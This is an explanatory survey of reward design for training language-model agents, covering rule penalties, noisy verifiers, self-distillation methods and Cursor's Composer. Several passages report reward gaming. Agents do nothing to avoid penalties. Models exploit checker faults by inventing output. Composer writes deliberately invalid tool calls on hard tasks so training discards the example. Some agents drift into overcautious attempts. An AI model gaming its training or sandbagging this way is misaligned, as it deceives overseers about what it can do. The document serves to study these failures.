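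Their remedy is to penalise bad actions along the way. Suppose four attempts to fix a bug all fail, and two of them also run a command that deletes files, which costs 0.5. The totals are 0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, and their mean is −0.25. The advantages are therefore +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, where GRPO without the penalty would give four zeros. (Dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.25, turns them into +1, +1, −1 and −1.)

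Li and Shi explain this through the variance of the scores within a group. If O is the outcome, Φ the score from the rules and β its weight, then

Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the outcome reward O is constant. Its variance and its covariance with the penalty Φ are then zero, so only β² Var(Φ) remains. But if all four attempts delete files, Φ is constant too and the signal disappears.

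The signal also provides limited information. It makes the two clean failures more probable, and it doesn't show how to fix the bug. Written feedback can supply that information.

In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved essentially none of the software bugs it trained on. With the outcome reward alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With rules that rewarded edits and tests and penalised repeating a failed command, it took 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but still fixed no bugs. Some of the increase was inevitable because the rules rewarded those actions, though the model also repeated failed commands less often.

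### Rules about how to do the job

Li and Shi designed RLVP for agents that act on someone's behalf, such as an assistant that phones a bank about a disputed bill. The agent might call outside business hours, call a person who has asked it to stop, or skip an identity check. None of these actions prevents it from settling the dispute, and some may help, so rewarding only the outcome doesn't discourage them. The agent in the grid had the same problem because its designer forgot about the hazard.

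Before each action takes effect, a program checks the current state and the proposed action against a set of fixed rules. If the action breaks a rule, the method penalises only the tokens that make up that action. If the action completes a required step, such as reading a file before changing it, those tokens receive a credit. The method normalises the rule scores and the outcome reward separately before combining them, so that neither dominates.

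This placement solves much of the credit-assignment problem. When Li and Shi instead added the same scores to one total for the whole attempt, as in a simple form of reward shaping, the agent needed about twice as many attempts to reach the target success rate on the file task.

In simulated system administration and customer service, agents trained on the outcome alone solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt. With RLVP, they kept a high success rate and almost never broke a rule. Li and Shi then tried TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real computer terminal. They trained Qwen3-4B five times with each method and penalised destructive commands:

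| Average over five runs | Outcome reward only | RLVP |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.122 | 0.097 |
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |

Violations fell by 82%, far more than the variation between runs, and the agent did not achieve this by doing less. The success rates give little evidence about whether the penalty made the agent worse at its task. Both rates are close to zero, and they vary so much between runs that the penalty could plausibly have had no effect on success or cut it in half. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test the method on an agent that is good at its task.

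They also wrote the rules by hand, and they have not tested the method on live phone calls. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an assistant for phone calls and customer service. Claude Code, a coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, while the two authors directed it and reviewed its work by voice.

### The cheapest way to avoid a penalty

In the example with four failed attempts, the agent might have done nothing in the two clean ones, but they would still get an advantage of +0.25.

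Suppose a task takes ten actions, each with a 5% chance of a violation that carries a penalty of 0.5. Attempting the task then brings an average penalty of 0.25, while doing nothing brings none. If success gives a reward of 1, attempting the task is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 25%. If success gives no reward, it is never worthwhile. Agents in earlier experiments also learned to avoid penalties by doing nothing. For example, some learned not to move in a grid with lava.

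Li and Shi tested a penalty on its own in theorem proving. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, examined each step, and the agent lost reward for every step Lean rejected. The success rate fell to about zero in all three runs. When they added a reward for progress, two runs still collapsed and the third reached a perfect score. The three reward schemes without a penalty did not collapse in any run. Rejected steps are a normal part of searching for a proof, so this penalty discouraged the agent from searching.

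An agent that loses reward only for bad actions can avoid the loss by not acting. Zhu and colleagues' models, which learned well from penalties alone, couldn't avoid the penalty this way because it applied to every incorrect answer, including a blank one.

From these results, Li and Shi derive four design rules:

| Rule | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Penalise specific bad actions, never a lack of progress | The agent avoids unproductive steps by taking no steps |
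| Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act | The agent stops trying |
| Pair each penalty with a credit for the matching good action | The agent learns to comply more slowly and less reliably |
| Make sure the agent sometimes tries the good action and can't fake it | The credit never applies, or the agent games it |

The last rule comes partly from a task with a hidden requirement. To change a protected file, the agent first had to read another file and request access. If it didn't, the computer reported success but left the protected file unchanged. The untrained model never read the other file, even with the rule in its instructions, so no reward could reinforce that step, and every reward-based method failed. After a single demonstration, the agent succeeded every time on new examples.

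The full RLVP method also includes a few scripted demonstrations, credits, and a gradual removal of the rule scores once the agent complies. In an ablation on the simulated tasks, penalties without the credits and demonstrations did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and well behaved, so the good results on those tasks should be attributed to the full method rather than to the penalties alone.

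Rules can also fail to cover what makes a task hard. In a simulated airline customer-service task, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the agent to stop making the calls that needed confirmation. Rules taken from the airline's own policy prevented this, but the agent's average reward rose only to 0.35, compared with 0.50 for training on the outcome alone. Much of the difficulty was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, and no rule covered that.

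### Paying for progress

Rule-based checks can also reward good steps. In theorem proving, the agent received a reward each time Lean confirmed that fewer goals were left to prove, so failed proofs got different scores depending on how far they progressed.

On algebra problems, the credit reduced the training rounds needed to reach 90% success from 7.0 to 4.4 for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 8.5 to 5.4 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Without the credit, three of the larger model's five runs broke down. A gentler optimiser prevented this but took 19.2 rounds. Final success was nearly the same in every case, so the credit mostly made training faster and more stable. Li and Shi ran each setting five times after an early single run showed a 2.4-fold speed-up that reversed when they repeated it.

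A reward for progress helps only if the agent makes some progress. In software repair, the natural measure of progress is the share of failing tests that now pass. Two-thirds of the 48 bugs that Li and Shi examined had only one failing test, so partial progress was impossible by this measure. On the rest, the larger model did not get any failing test to pass in 156 attempts. A penalty is easier to use on such tasks because a weak agent makes many detectable mistakes.

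Li and Shi call the progress measure a potential and present their work as selecting the useful signals from those that are safe in the sense of Ng and colleagues. But the credit they describe is not safe in that sense. If the potential is −β times the number of goals left, potential-based shaping without discounting adds β to the reward when a goal disappears and subtracts β when a new one appears. Li and Shi reward decreases in the number of goals but describe no penalty for increases. An agent that splits one goal into two and proves both would therefore collect 2β, while an agent that proves the original goal directly would collect β.

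The credit also stays with the agent when a proof fails. Potential-based shaping would take it back at the end and so give every attempt at the same problem the same total, and GRPO would again see four equal scores when all four fail. If training compares whole attempts by their totals, a progress reward can satisfy the condition or rescue an all-fail group, but it can't do both. (A method that credits each step separately could still use the shaping rewards.)

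The penalty also doesn't meet the condition, but like the plain penalty in the grid, it isn't meant to. Both scores can distort behaviour if they are used for too long. In the file task, agents that kept receiving them after mastering the work drifted towards long, overcautious attempts. In theorem proving, phasing out the credit made no clear difference.

### False alarms and misses

Nobody can write an exact rule for every kind of mistake, so Li and Shi tried using the agent's own model to detect violations in a customer-service task. The detector caught every violation, and only about 6% of its alarms were false. Agents trained with it still averaged 0.94 violations per attempt and never succeeded, while agents trained with the exact rule averaged 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33. A version of the detector that stayed fixed during training failed in the same way, so Li and Shi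 attribute the failure to the false alarms. The evidence is thin, because the exact rule's mean success rate of 0.33 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.47, is what one perfect run and two complete failures would produce.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, work out what detector errors do to training on right and wrong answers. A false alarm rejects a correct answer, and a miss accepts a wrong one. (In this literature, they are false negatives and false positives.) Suppose a fraction a = 0.2 of correct answers are rejected and a fraction m = 0.1 of wrong answers are accepted. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The gap between them has shrunk from 1 to

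1 − a − m = 0.7

If the errors are random, training still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model of GRPO, the agent improves if this gap is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python gave the same pattern.

False alarms are especially harmful on hard problems. If only one of eight attempts is correct and the checker rejects it, all eight appear to have failed and the model learns nothing. A miss reinforces a wrong answer, which can be worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that with a gap of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when false alarms dominated and 14.6 when misses dominated, compared with 20.8 under a perfect checker.

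Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The first estimates the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − m) / (1 − a − m)

In the example, an accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer now averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0. However, dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise, and the designer has to know both error rates.

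The second correction needs only the false-alarm rate, a. It gives accepted answers a weight of a = 0.2 and rejected answers a weight of a − 1 = −0.8. Correct answers then get an average of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the false alarms cancel out, while wrong answers get an average of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. In effect, the model learns from its wrong answers, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

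GRPO's usual normalisation cancels both corrections, just as it cancelled the harsher penalty in the grid. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrected values without normalising them within the group.

A small language model reviews a random sample of rejected answers to estimate the false-alarm rate. Suppose the checker accepts 40 answers and rejects 60, and the language model overturns 3 of the 15 rejections it reviews. That suggests 12 false alarms among the 60, for a rate of 12/(40 + 12), or 23%. Any mistakes the language model makes carry over into the estimate.

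With this estimate, the second correction raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain rule-based checker, across four models. Using a language model directly as the judge gave lower accuracy than the plain checker for all four, and left one model less accurate than before training. The corrections had a larger effect when Cai and colleagues added heavy artificial errors that depended partly on the answer's format. Accuracy then fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without a correction and rose to 31.9% with the second one.

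Researchers disagree about how much noise matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that a programming model stayed within about 1 point of training without noise when noise was at most 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though they don't claim this holds generally. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats checker errors as often fixable and wrong reference answers as the lasting problem.

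The pattern of the errors helps explain the disagreement. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a perfect checker, then gave the checker specific faults. When it rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. When it accepted any answer containing a particular word, the result depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

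A model could add the word "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but when the word was "python", it started writing code and making up the output. The models learned to produce the faulty cases, so the miss rate at the start of training did not predict the damage. The Road Runner agent similarly found deaths that its Blocker missed.

False alarms were mostly harmless in that experiment because a model could write the same correct answer in another format. But if a detector flags an action that the task requires, the agent can't substitute another and may stop attempting the task. This could have happened with Li and Shi's critic, but they don't report which actions it wrongly flagged.

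## Written feedback turned into a training signal

When a program fails a test, the computer usually prints the type of error, the line where it happened and the input that triggered it. GRPO reduces all of this to a score of 0, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, even when the error messages contain enough detail to fix the bug.

A language model can often write a better answer when its prompt includes written feedback on its earlier attempt. But the feedback won't be there the next time the model is given a similar problem, so training has to build the effect of the feedback into the model itself to prevent a repeat of the mistake.

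### Rescoring an answer

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do this with *self-distillation policy optimisation*, or SDPO. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. The environment tests each answer and returns its output, such as an error message.
3. The program adds this output to the prompt, along with a correct answer from the same group if there is one. The model then recomputes the probability of every token in its original answer, without writing anything new.
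4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, the ones without feedback, towards the recomputed ones.

The same model is therefore both student and teacher, and the only difference is that the teacher's prompt includes the feedback. In one example, the model had to write a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and its answer ended the range at n + 1. The feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the model gave a much lower probability to the wrong part of its answer and nearly the same probability to the rest, although the feedback contained no corrected code.

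The quantity that training reduces is

loss = sum over positions of KL(probabilities without feedback ‖ probabilities with feedback)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The program holds the second set fixed during the update because otherwise the model could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

This works out as a policy-gradient update in which every possible token at every position has its own advantage:

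advantage of a token = ln(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

Suppose that at one position the model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.2. The feedback changes these to 0.1 and 0.8:

| Token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage | Change in the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 | −0.51 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.8 | +1.39 | +0.46 |
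| All others | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 | +0.05 |

The last column, for a step size of 1, is the token's probability without feedback multiplied by the gap between its advantage and the average advantage. The average here is −0.94. The other tokens' advantages are above it, so they gain slightly even though the teacher assigns them lower probabilities than the student does.

Unlike in GRPO, the advantage is close to zero wherever the feedback makes no difference, so most of the correction applies to the mistake. Rescoring an answer also takes much less time than writing one.

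The teacher must not change too quickly. When it was an exact copy of the current student, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start of training and 49.3% with one that slowly followed the student.

### Where it beat GRPO

The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 problems from programming contests. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also tried averaging SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in the answer got the same number, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but beat GRPO, so both the content of the feedback and its placement on specific tokens seem to help.

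In the tests on science questions and tool use, there were no error messages. The only feedback was a correct answer from the same group, when the model had found one. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. These are the best accuracies within five hours of training, in per cent:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
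| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

GRPO outperformed SDPO in biology with both models and in tool use with Olmo3. Much of SDPO's overall lead comes from one result, chemistry with Olmo3. Its average lead across the other nine comparisons is about 1 point.

With SDPO, a model can also learn from a problem it has never solved, as long as its failed attempts produce informative messages. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of nine very hard programming problems. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases. Independent attempts without training found one in 41.5%, and a long conversation that kept adding feedback to the prompt found one in 35.6%.

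SDPO depends on how well the model can use feedback in its prompt, which generally improves with size. In the Qwen3 family, SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO at 0.6 billion parameters, but its lead grew with model size. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did worse than GRPO. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt the stronger ones.

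### The re-test on new problems

The programming result has a serious weakness. The model trained and was tested on the same 131 problems, and only half of each problem's test cases were hidden during training. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, divided the problems into two halves, trained on one and tested on the other. After 200 steps, accuracy on the unseen problems had changed by this many points:

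| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO was ahead on the training problems after 80 steps, when the original comparison ended. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps with both Qwen models, but not with Olmo3. The 48.8% figure therefore shows that SDPO quickly improves a model on the problems it trains on, which is useful for someone who needs to solve one hard problem. It isn't evidence that the model has become a better programmer.

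Models trained with SDPO and GRPO did about equally well on the science subject they trained on. But when Qwen3-8B trained on chemistry with SDPO, its average accuracy on the other four tasks fell by 16.6 points, whereas with GRPO it rose by 1.6. Training on tool use was the exception, raising that average by 0.9 points with SDPO and lowering it by 2.1 with GRPO.

One likely cause is that the teacher has already seen the answer, so it expresses little doubt. A model working without the answer often writes "wait" or "perhaps" before it reconsiders a step, and training it to match the teacher removes these words. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, and presented this as more efficient reasoning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that suppressing expressions of uncertainty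 is associated with better results in some subjects, including chemistry, and worse results in others.

Performance seems to suffer most in mathematics. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), SDPO's score on maths problems dropped to zero within 20 steps when training started from Qwen3-8B-Base, a version without instruction training. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) describes a run in which the model endlessly repeated the command that marks a final answer. Because the teacher was derived from the student, it also gave the repeated command a high probability, so each update made the repetition more likely.

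Robert and Qader (2026) review this kind of training for mathematics in *One Symptom, Three Levers* and identify the training's main failure as a gradual narrowing of the model's reasoning. A partial remedy is to mix the teacher's probabilities with those of the original, untrained model at points where the student is uncertain. This raised average accuracy by up to 4.1 points in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026).

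### A better teacher can still make the student worse

Another objection is that a step on SDPO's loss can lower the student's average reward even when it moves the student towards a better teacher. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, presented at ICML.

Their example has three possible answers. The two columns on the right show the result of one small idealised step (of size 0.1) with SDPO's loss and with DistIL, their alternative:

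| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After SDPO step | After DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.386 | 0.410 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.552 | 0.515 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The teacher is better on average because it gives the excellent answer more often. But the student and teacher differ most on the mediocre answer, which the student gives nine times as often. Most of the probability that SDPO's step moves therefore comes from that answer. About four-fifths of the moved probability goes to the bad answer, because that answer was already common, and the average reward falls.

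The same thing can happen with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that Hübotter and colleagues used to make training more stable. If the teacher stayed fixed and training continued long enough, the student in this example would still end up matching it, with a reward of 0.325. The proof shows that the student's reward can fall along the way. In practice the teacher changes along with the student, so the drop may be permanent.

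DistIL uses a different loss, called forward cross-entropy:

loss = −(sum over tokens of teacher's probability × ln student's probability)

With this loss, the idealised step moves every probability one-tenth of the way to the teacher's, so the average reward rises by one-tenth of the teacher's lead, or 0.005. DistIL is a variant of DAgger, the method for training robots, and like DAgger it trains on situations the student gets into by itself. It can also work from samples of what the teacher would write, so the teacher could be a person or an outside model whose probabilities are hidden.

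The guarantee assumes that the teacher is better on average, that the model can move its probabilities in exactly the required direction, and that the step doesn't change which situations the student encounters.

Agrawal and colleagues also object that SDPO corrects each token separately. If an early choice leads the student into a situation where it later disagrees with the teacher, SDPO corrects the later tokens but not the early choice. DistIL adds a term that makes such early choices less likely. In a two-step example, this raises the reward earned from 1/3 to 2/5. However, later disagreement with the teacher is only a rough sign that an earlier choice was wrong. The example places the reward on a choice that the term makes more likely. If the reward were on the choice that leads to disagreement, the term would lower the reward earned from 1/3 to 1/5.

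With Qwen3-8B, DistIL averaged 76.1% on the four science subjects, compared with 73.0% for SDPO. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. However, this test followed SDPO's set-up, so it has the same overlap between training and test problems.

The maths results are better evidence, because the test problems came from separate competitions. The researchers trained on 738 very hard problems, with correct solutions as the feedback. GRPO didn't change the models, because every attempt failed. For the smaller of the two models, Qwen3-4B, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 50.3% to 55.3% with DistIL and fell to 49.6% with SDPO. Such gains may not come from the correct solutions. Adhinarta and colleagues, who didn't test DistIL, studied a related self-distillation method for maths and found that showing the teacher a correct solution barely changed its predictions. Most of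 the improvement came from using a teacher that reasoned at length to train a student that did not.

### Training the first answer on the second

A model can use criticism to write a new answer instead of rescoring the failed one. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, study this for cases where a judge can criticise answers during training but no critic will be available later. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts improved the second answer but did little for the first. The model had learned to use criticism, which doesn't help a user who wants a good first answer.

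Their first method trains the model to produce the revised answer when it sees only the original question. Each revision gets this weight:

weight = reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first answers

Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, for an average score of 0.25, and the criticism leads to eight correct revisions. Each revision gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the model learns to give such answers on the first attempt. If the program subtracted the average score of the revisions instead, as GRPO would, all eight weights would be zero. This would happen often with good criticism, because most revisions would be correct.

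The revisions come from a model that has read the criticism, so they aren't typical of what it would write otherwise. In theory, the program should correct for this by multiplying each weight by a ratio of probabilities, but over a long answer this ratio varies so widely that it makes training unstable. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving the ratio out and accepting some bias.

The second method trains the model to predict the criticism. This lets the model learn from every failed answer and later criticise its own work when no judge is present. Both methods beat GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition maths and creative writing.

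Writing a revision takes more compute than rescoring, but the revision can be checked. Song and colleagues' first method gives wrong revisions a negative weight, so misleading criticism does less damage. SDPO has no such check and trains the student towards whatever probabilities the teacher produces.

### The decisive mistake in a long task

An agent working on a long task may take dozens of actions before it fails, and most of them may be harmless. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the harmful ones in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household jobs such as heating an egg. A program that knows the whole state of the house can calculate the shortest way to finish the job. The paper calls an action a *pivotal mistake* if it makes the shortest way longer or the job impossible.

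In the failed attempts of three Qwen3 models, 59% contained a pivotal mistake. The first typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30, and the agent then spent the rest of its turns without recovering. The researchers replayed 72 such failures by Qwen3-8B and changed a few actions:

| Change | Success rate in the replay |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Correct action forced at a later turn | 17% |
| Correct action forced at the pivotal mistake | 59% |
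| Mistake left in place, correct actions forced at the next two turns | 58% |

Helping the agent recover worked as well as preventing the mistake.

Ordinary self-distillation removed the agent's original mistakes without teaching it the correct actions. After 120 training steps with a method closely related to SDPO, the share of tasks that failed had dropped from 79% to 56%, but failures that followed a pivotal mistake had only dropped from 51% to 49%. The typical probability of the original mistakes fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001. However, the correct action still had a probability below 1% in every case, so the agent usually made a different mistake.

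The update rule explains why. In the example at the start of this section, the right token had a probability of 0.2 before the feedback, and its score rose by 0.46. If the right token had started at 0.0002, with the wrong token taking up the rest, its score would have risen by only about 0.002. This feedback can quickly suppress a bad action, but it is slow to teach a good action that the model almost never takes.

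PivotOPD deals with prevention and recovery separately. After each attempt, a larger model reads the whole record, picks out a few turns where the agent may have gone wrong, and names a better action for each. If the agent did something different, the program treats the turn as pivotal. It puts the better action into the prompt as a hint and rescores the agent's response, much as SDPO does. (Cursor's coding assistant Composer also learns from hints placed where something went wrong.)

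To teach recovery, the program starts from the situation the mistake created. The larger model suggests a sensible next action, and the agent writes a response with that action as a hint. Training then makes the agent more likely to write this response without the hint. Because the agent has already written the response, the size of the update no longer depends on how rarely it would have written it without the hint.

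A Qwen3-1.7B agent trained with PivotOPD completed 73.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 68.2% for the best of 13 other methods and 42.7% for GRPO. A Qwen3-8B agent completed 93.0% with PivotOPD and 90.8% with the best alternative. For a model from another family, PivotOPD added 3.2 percentage points to the share of real software issues it could fix, while ordinary self-distillation added 0.2.

Placing the hints at random turns reduced the smaller agent's success rate from 73.7% to 62.6%, so choosing the right turn matters a great deal. The evidence for recovery training is more mixed. Prevention alone reached 72.5% on ALFWorld, only 1.2 points lower than prevention and recovery together. But recovery training made the agent much better at continuing after a pivotal mistake, and it raised the best validation score by 21.5 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

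PivotOPD also depends on a more capable model to name the actions. When Qwen3-8B named them itself, its ALFWorld result was 10.2 points lower, although PivotOPD still beat the other methods under the same restriction.

### When the record of a failure makes a repeat more likely

All these methods assume that information about a mistake will steer the model away from it. For small models, this can be false. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), Gumaan tests what happens when an agent tries an action, fails, and then has the failed action and its error message in its prompt, as most agent software arranges. He defines the *corrective gain* as

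corrective gain = ln(probability of the failed action before the attempt) − ln(probability of the same action after the failure is on record)

If the probability falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the gain is +1.61 and the feedback has worked. If it rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the gain is −1.61. Gumaan calls a negative gain *feedback inversion*.

He tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters on calls to simulated office tools, such as a calendar. The gain was negative for all six. It averaged −17.4 per call, or about −1.03 per token, so the odds of each token rose by a factor of 2.8. Among four possible calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Three of the models also repaired short Python programs using real error messages, and the gain per token was about the same.

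When each model wrote its most likely next call, it repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. Most of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, whose rates were 27% to 43%. Two of the other models never repeated a call exactly.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that only acknowledged the call. The failed call with this neutral reply accounted for 83% of the increase. Language models tend to continue patterns already in their prompt, such as the failed call. The error message itself made a repeat slightly more likely in the office tasks and slightly less likely in program repair. Neither more detailed messages nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference.

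Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. A note reading only "attempt 1 failed" worked about as well, which suggests the benefit came from leaving out the call.

Gumaan then let a model with half a billion parameters work through 24 tasks by itself:

| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure |
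|---|---|---|
| The call and its error stay in the prompt | 42% | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% |
| A description replaces the call | 33% | 16% |
| The program deletes the failed call | 33% | 80% |
| The call stays, but the program blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failure from the prompt led to the most repetition, because the model always chose its most likely action, so an identical prompt produced an identical call. A model that samples its actions might make a different call. Blocking or describing the failed call greatly reduced repetition but didn't increase the number of tasks solved. The model often couldn't produce a better action, which is the problem PivotOPD's recovery training addresses.

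These measurements bear directly on SDPO. If the advantages of all the tokens in a failed answer are added up, the total is

ln(probability of the answer with feedback / probability without it)

SDPO's advantages for the failed answer add up to the corrective gain of that feedback with its sign reversed. If the gain is negative, the total advantage is positive, and SDPO may reinforce the mistake it is supposed to correct. For example, a gain of −1.03 per token would mean an average advantage of +1.03.

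SDPO's standard prompt avoids the main danger because the added feedback doesn't include the failed answer. When Hübotter and colleagues included it, the share of the teacher's new answers that produced the same test output as the original rose from 10.1% to 30.0%, and the trained student's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. They used an 8-billion-parameter model, so the problem doesn't seem to be limited to the very small models that Gumaan tested. Gumaan found a weaker effect in larger models within each family, but had no evidence on whether, or at what size, it disappears.

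Leaving out the answer may not be enough, since error messages often quote the faulty line. In Gumaan's tests, a second copy of the failed call inside the error message made a repeat even more likely. Even when a description replaced the call, the average gain in the office tasks was about −4 for a whole call. This doesn't prove that SDPO would teach the wrong call, because right and wrong calls share most of their tokens and the description may have made the shared ones more likely. The feedback needs to lower the probability of the failed call relative to the correct one. A designer can check this before training on a sample of known mistakes, using the exact prompt that the teacher will see. Gumaan's test took only a few hundred scoring passes per model, on a laptop.

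## A coding assistant corrected in production: Cursor's Composer

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how customers use it. Composer reads and edits a user's files and runs commands. Cursor corrects it with rewards based on users' reactions and with written hints placed at the turn where the model went wrong. This account of both methods relies on Cursor's own posts, which omit most of the formulas. SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

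### Rewards from people at work

Cursor first trained a simpler model this way. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, showing it is worth on average

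0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model had mostly stopped showing suggestions that people would have rejected.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the same approach for Composer in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Coding models usually train in simulated environments, but Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The simulated computer isn't perfect either. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect when its environment is fake.

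Each cycle of live training starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, and tests the new version on benchmarks that include tasks from its own engineers' work. If the new version shows no serious decline, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained.

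In comparisons between versions of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and latency fell by 10.3%. In the post, Cursor doesn't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points, or how much they could vary by chance. The figure for edits is also hard to interpret, because a model can raise it by attempting only safe edits.

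### Broken calls that cost nothing

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing *tool calls*, which are instructions in a fixed format that other software carries out. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer then learned to write an invalid call when it was likely to fail at the task.

Cursor hasn't published the rewards, but an example with invented numbers shows why the model benefited from making invalid calls on hard tasks. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. Trying a task with a 20% chance of success is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. If the model makes an invalid call instead, the example is discarded and produces no update, which in a simple policy-gradient method has the same effect as a reward of 0. The invalid call is therefore better than trying. On a task with a 90% chance of success, trying is worth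 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a valid call is better.

Training did not need to reward broken calls to make them more likely. Penalizing failed attempts shifted some probability to broken calls, the only kind of output that training never punished. The users' reactions may have been accurate, but Cursor's filter removed these examples before the reactions could affect training.

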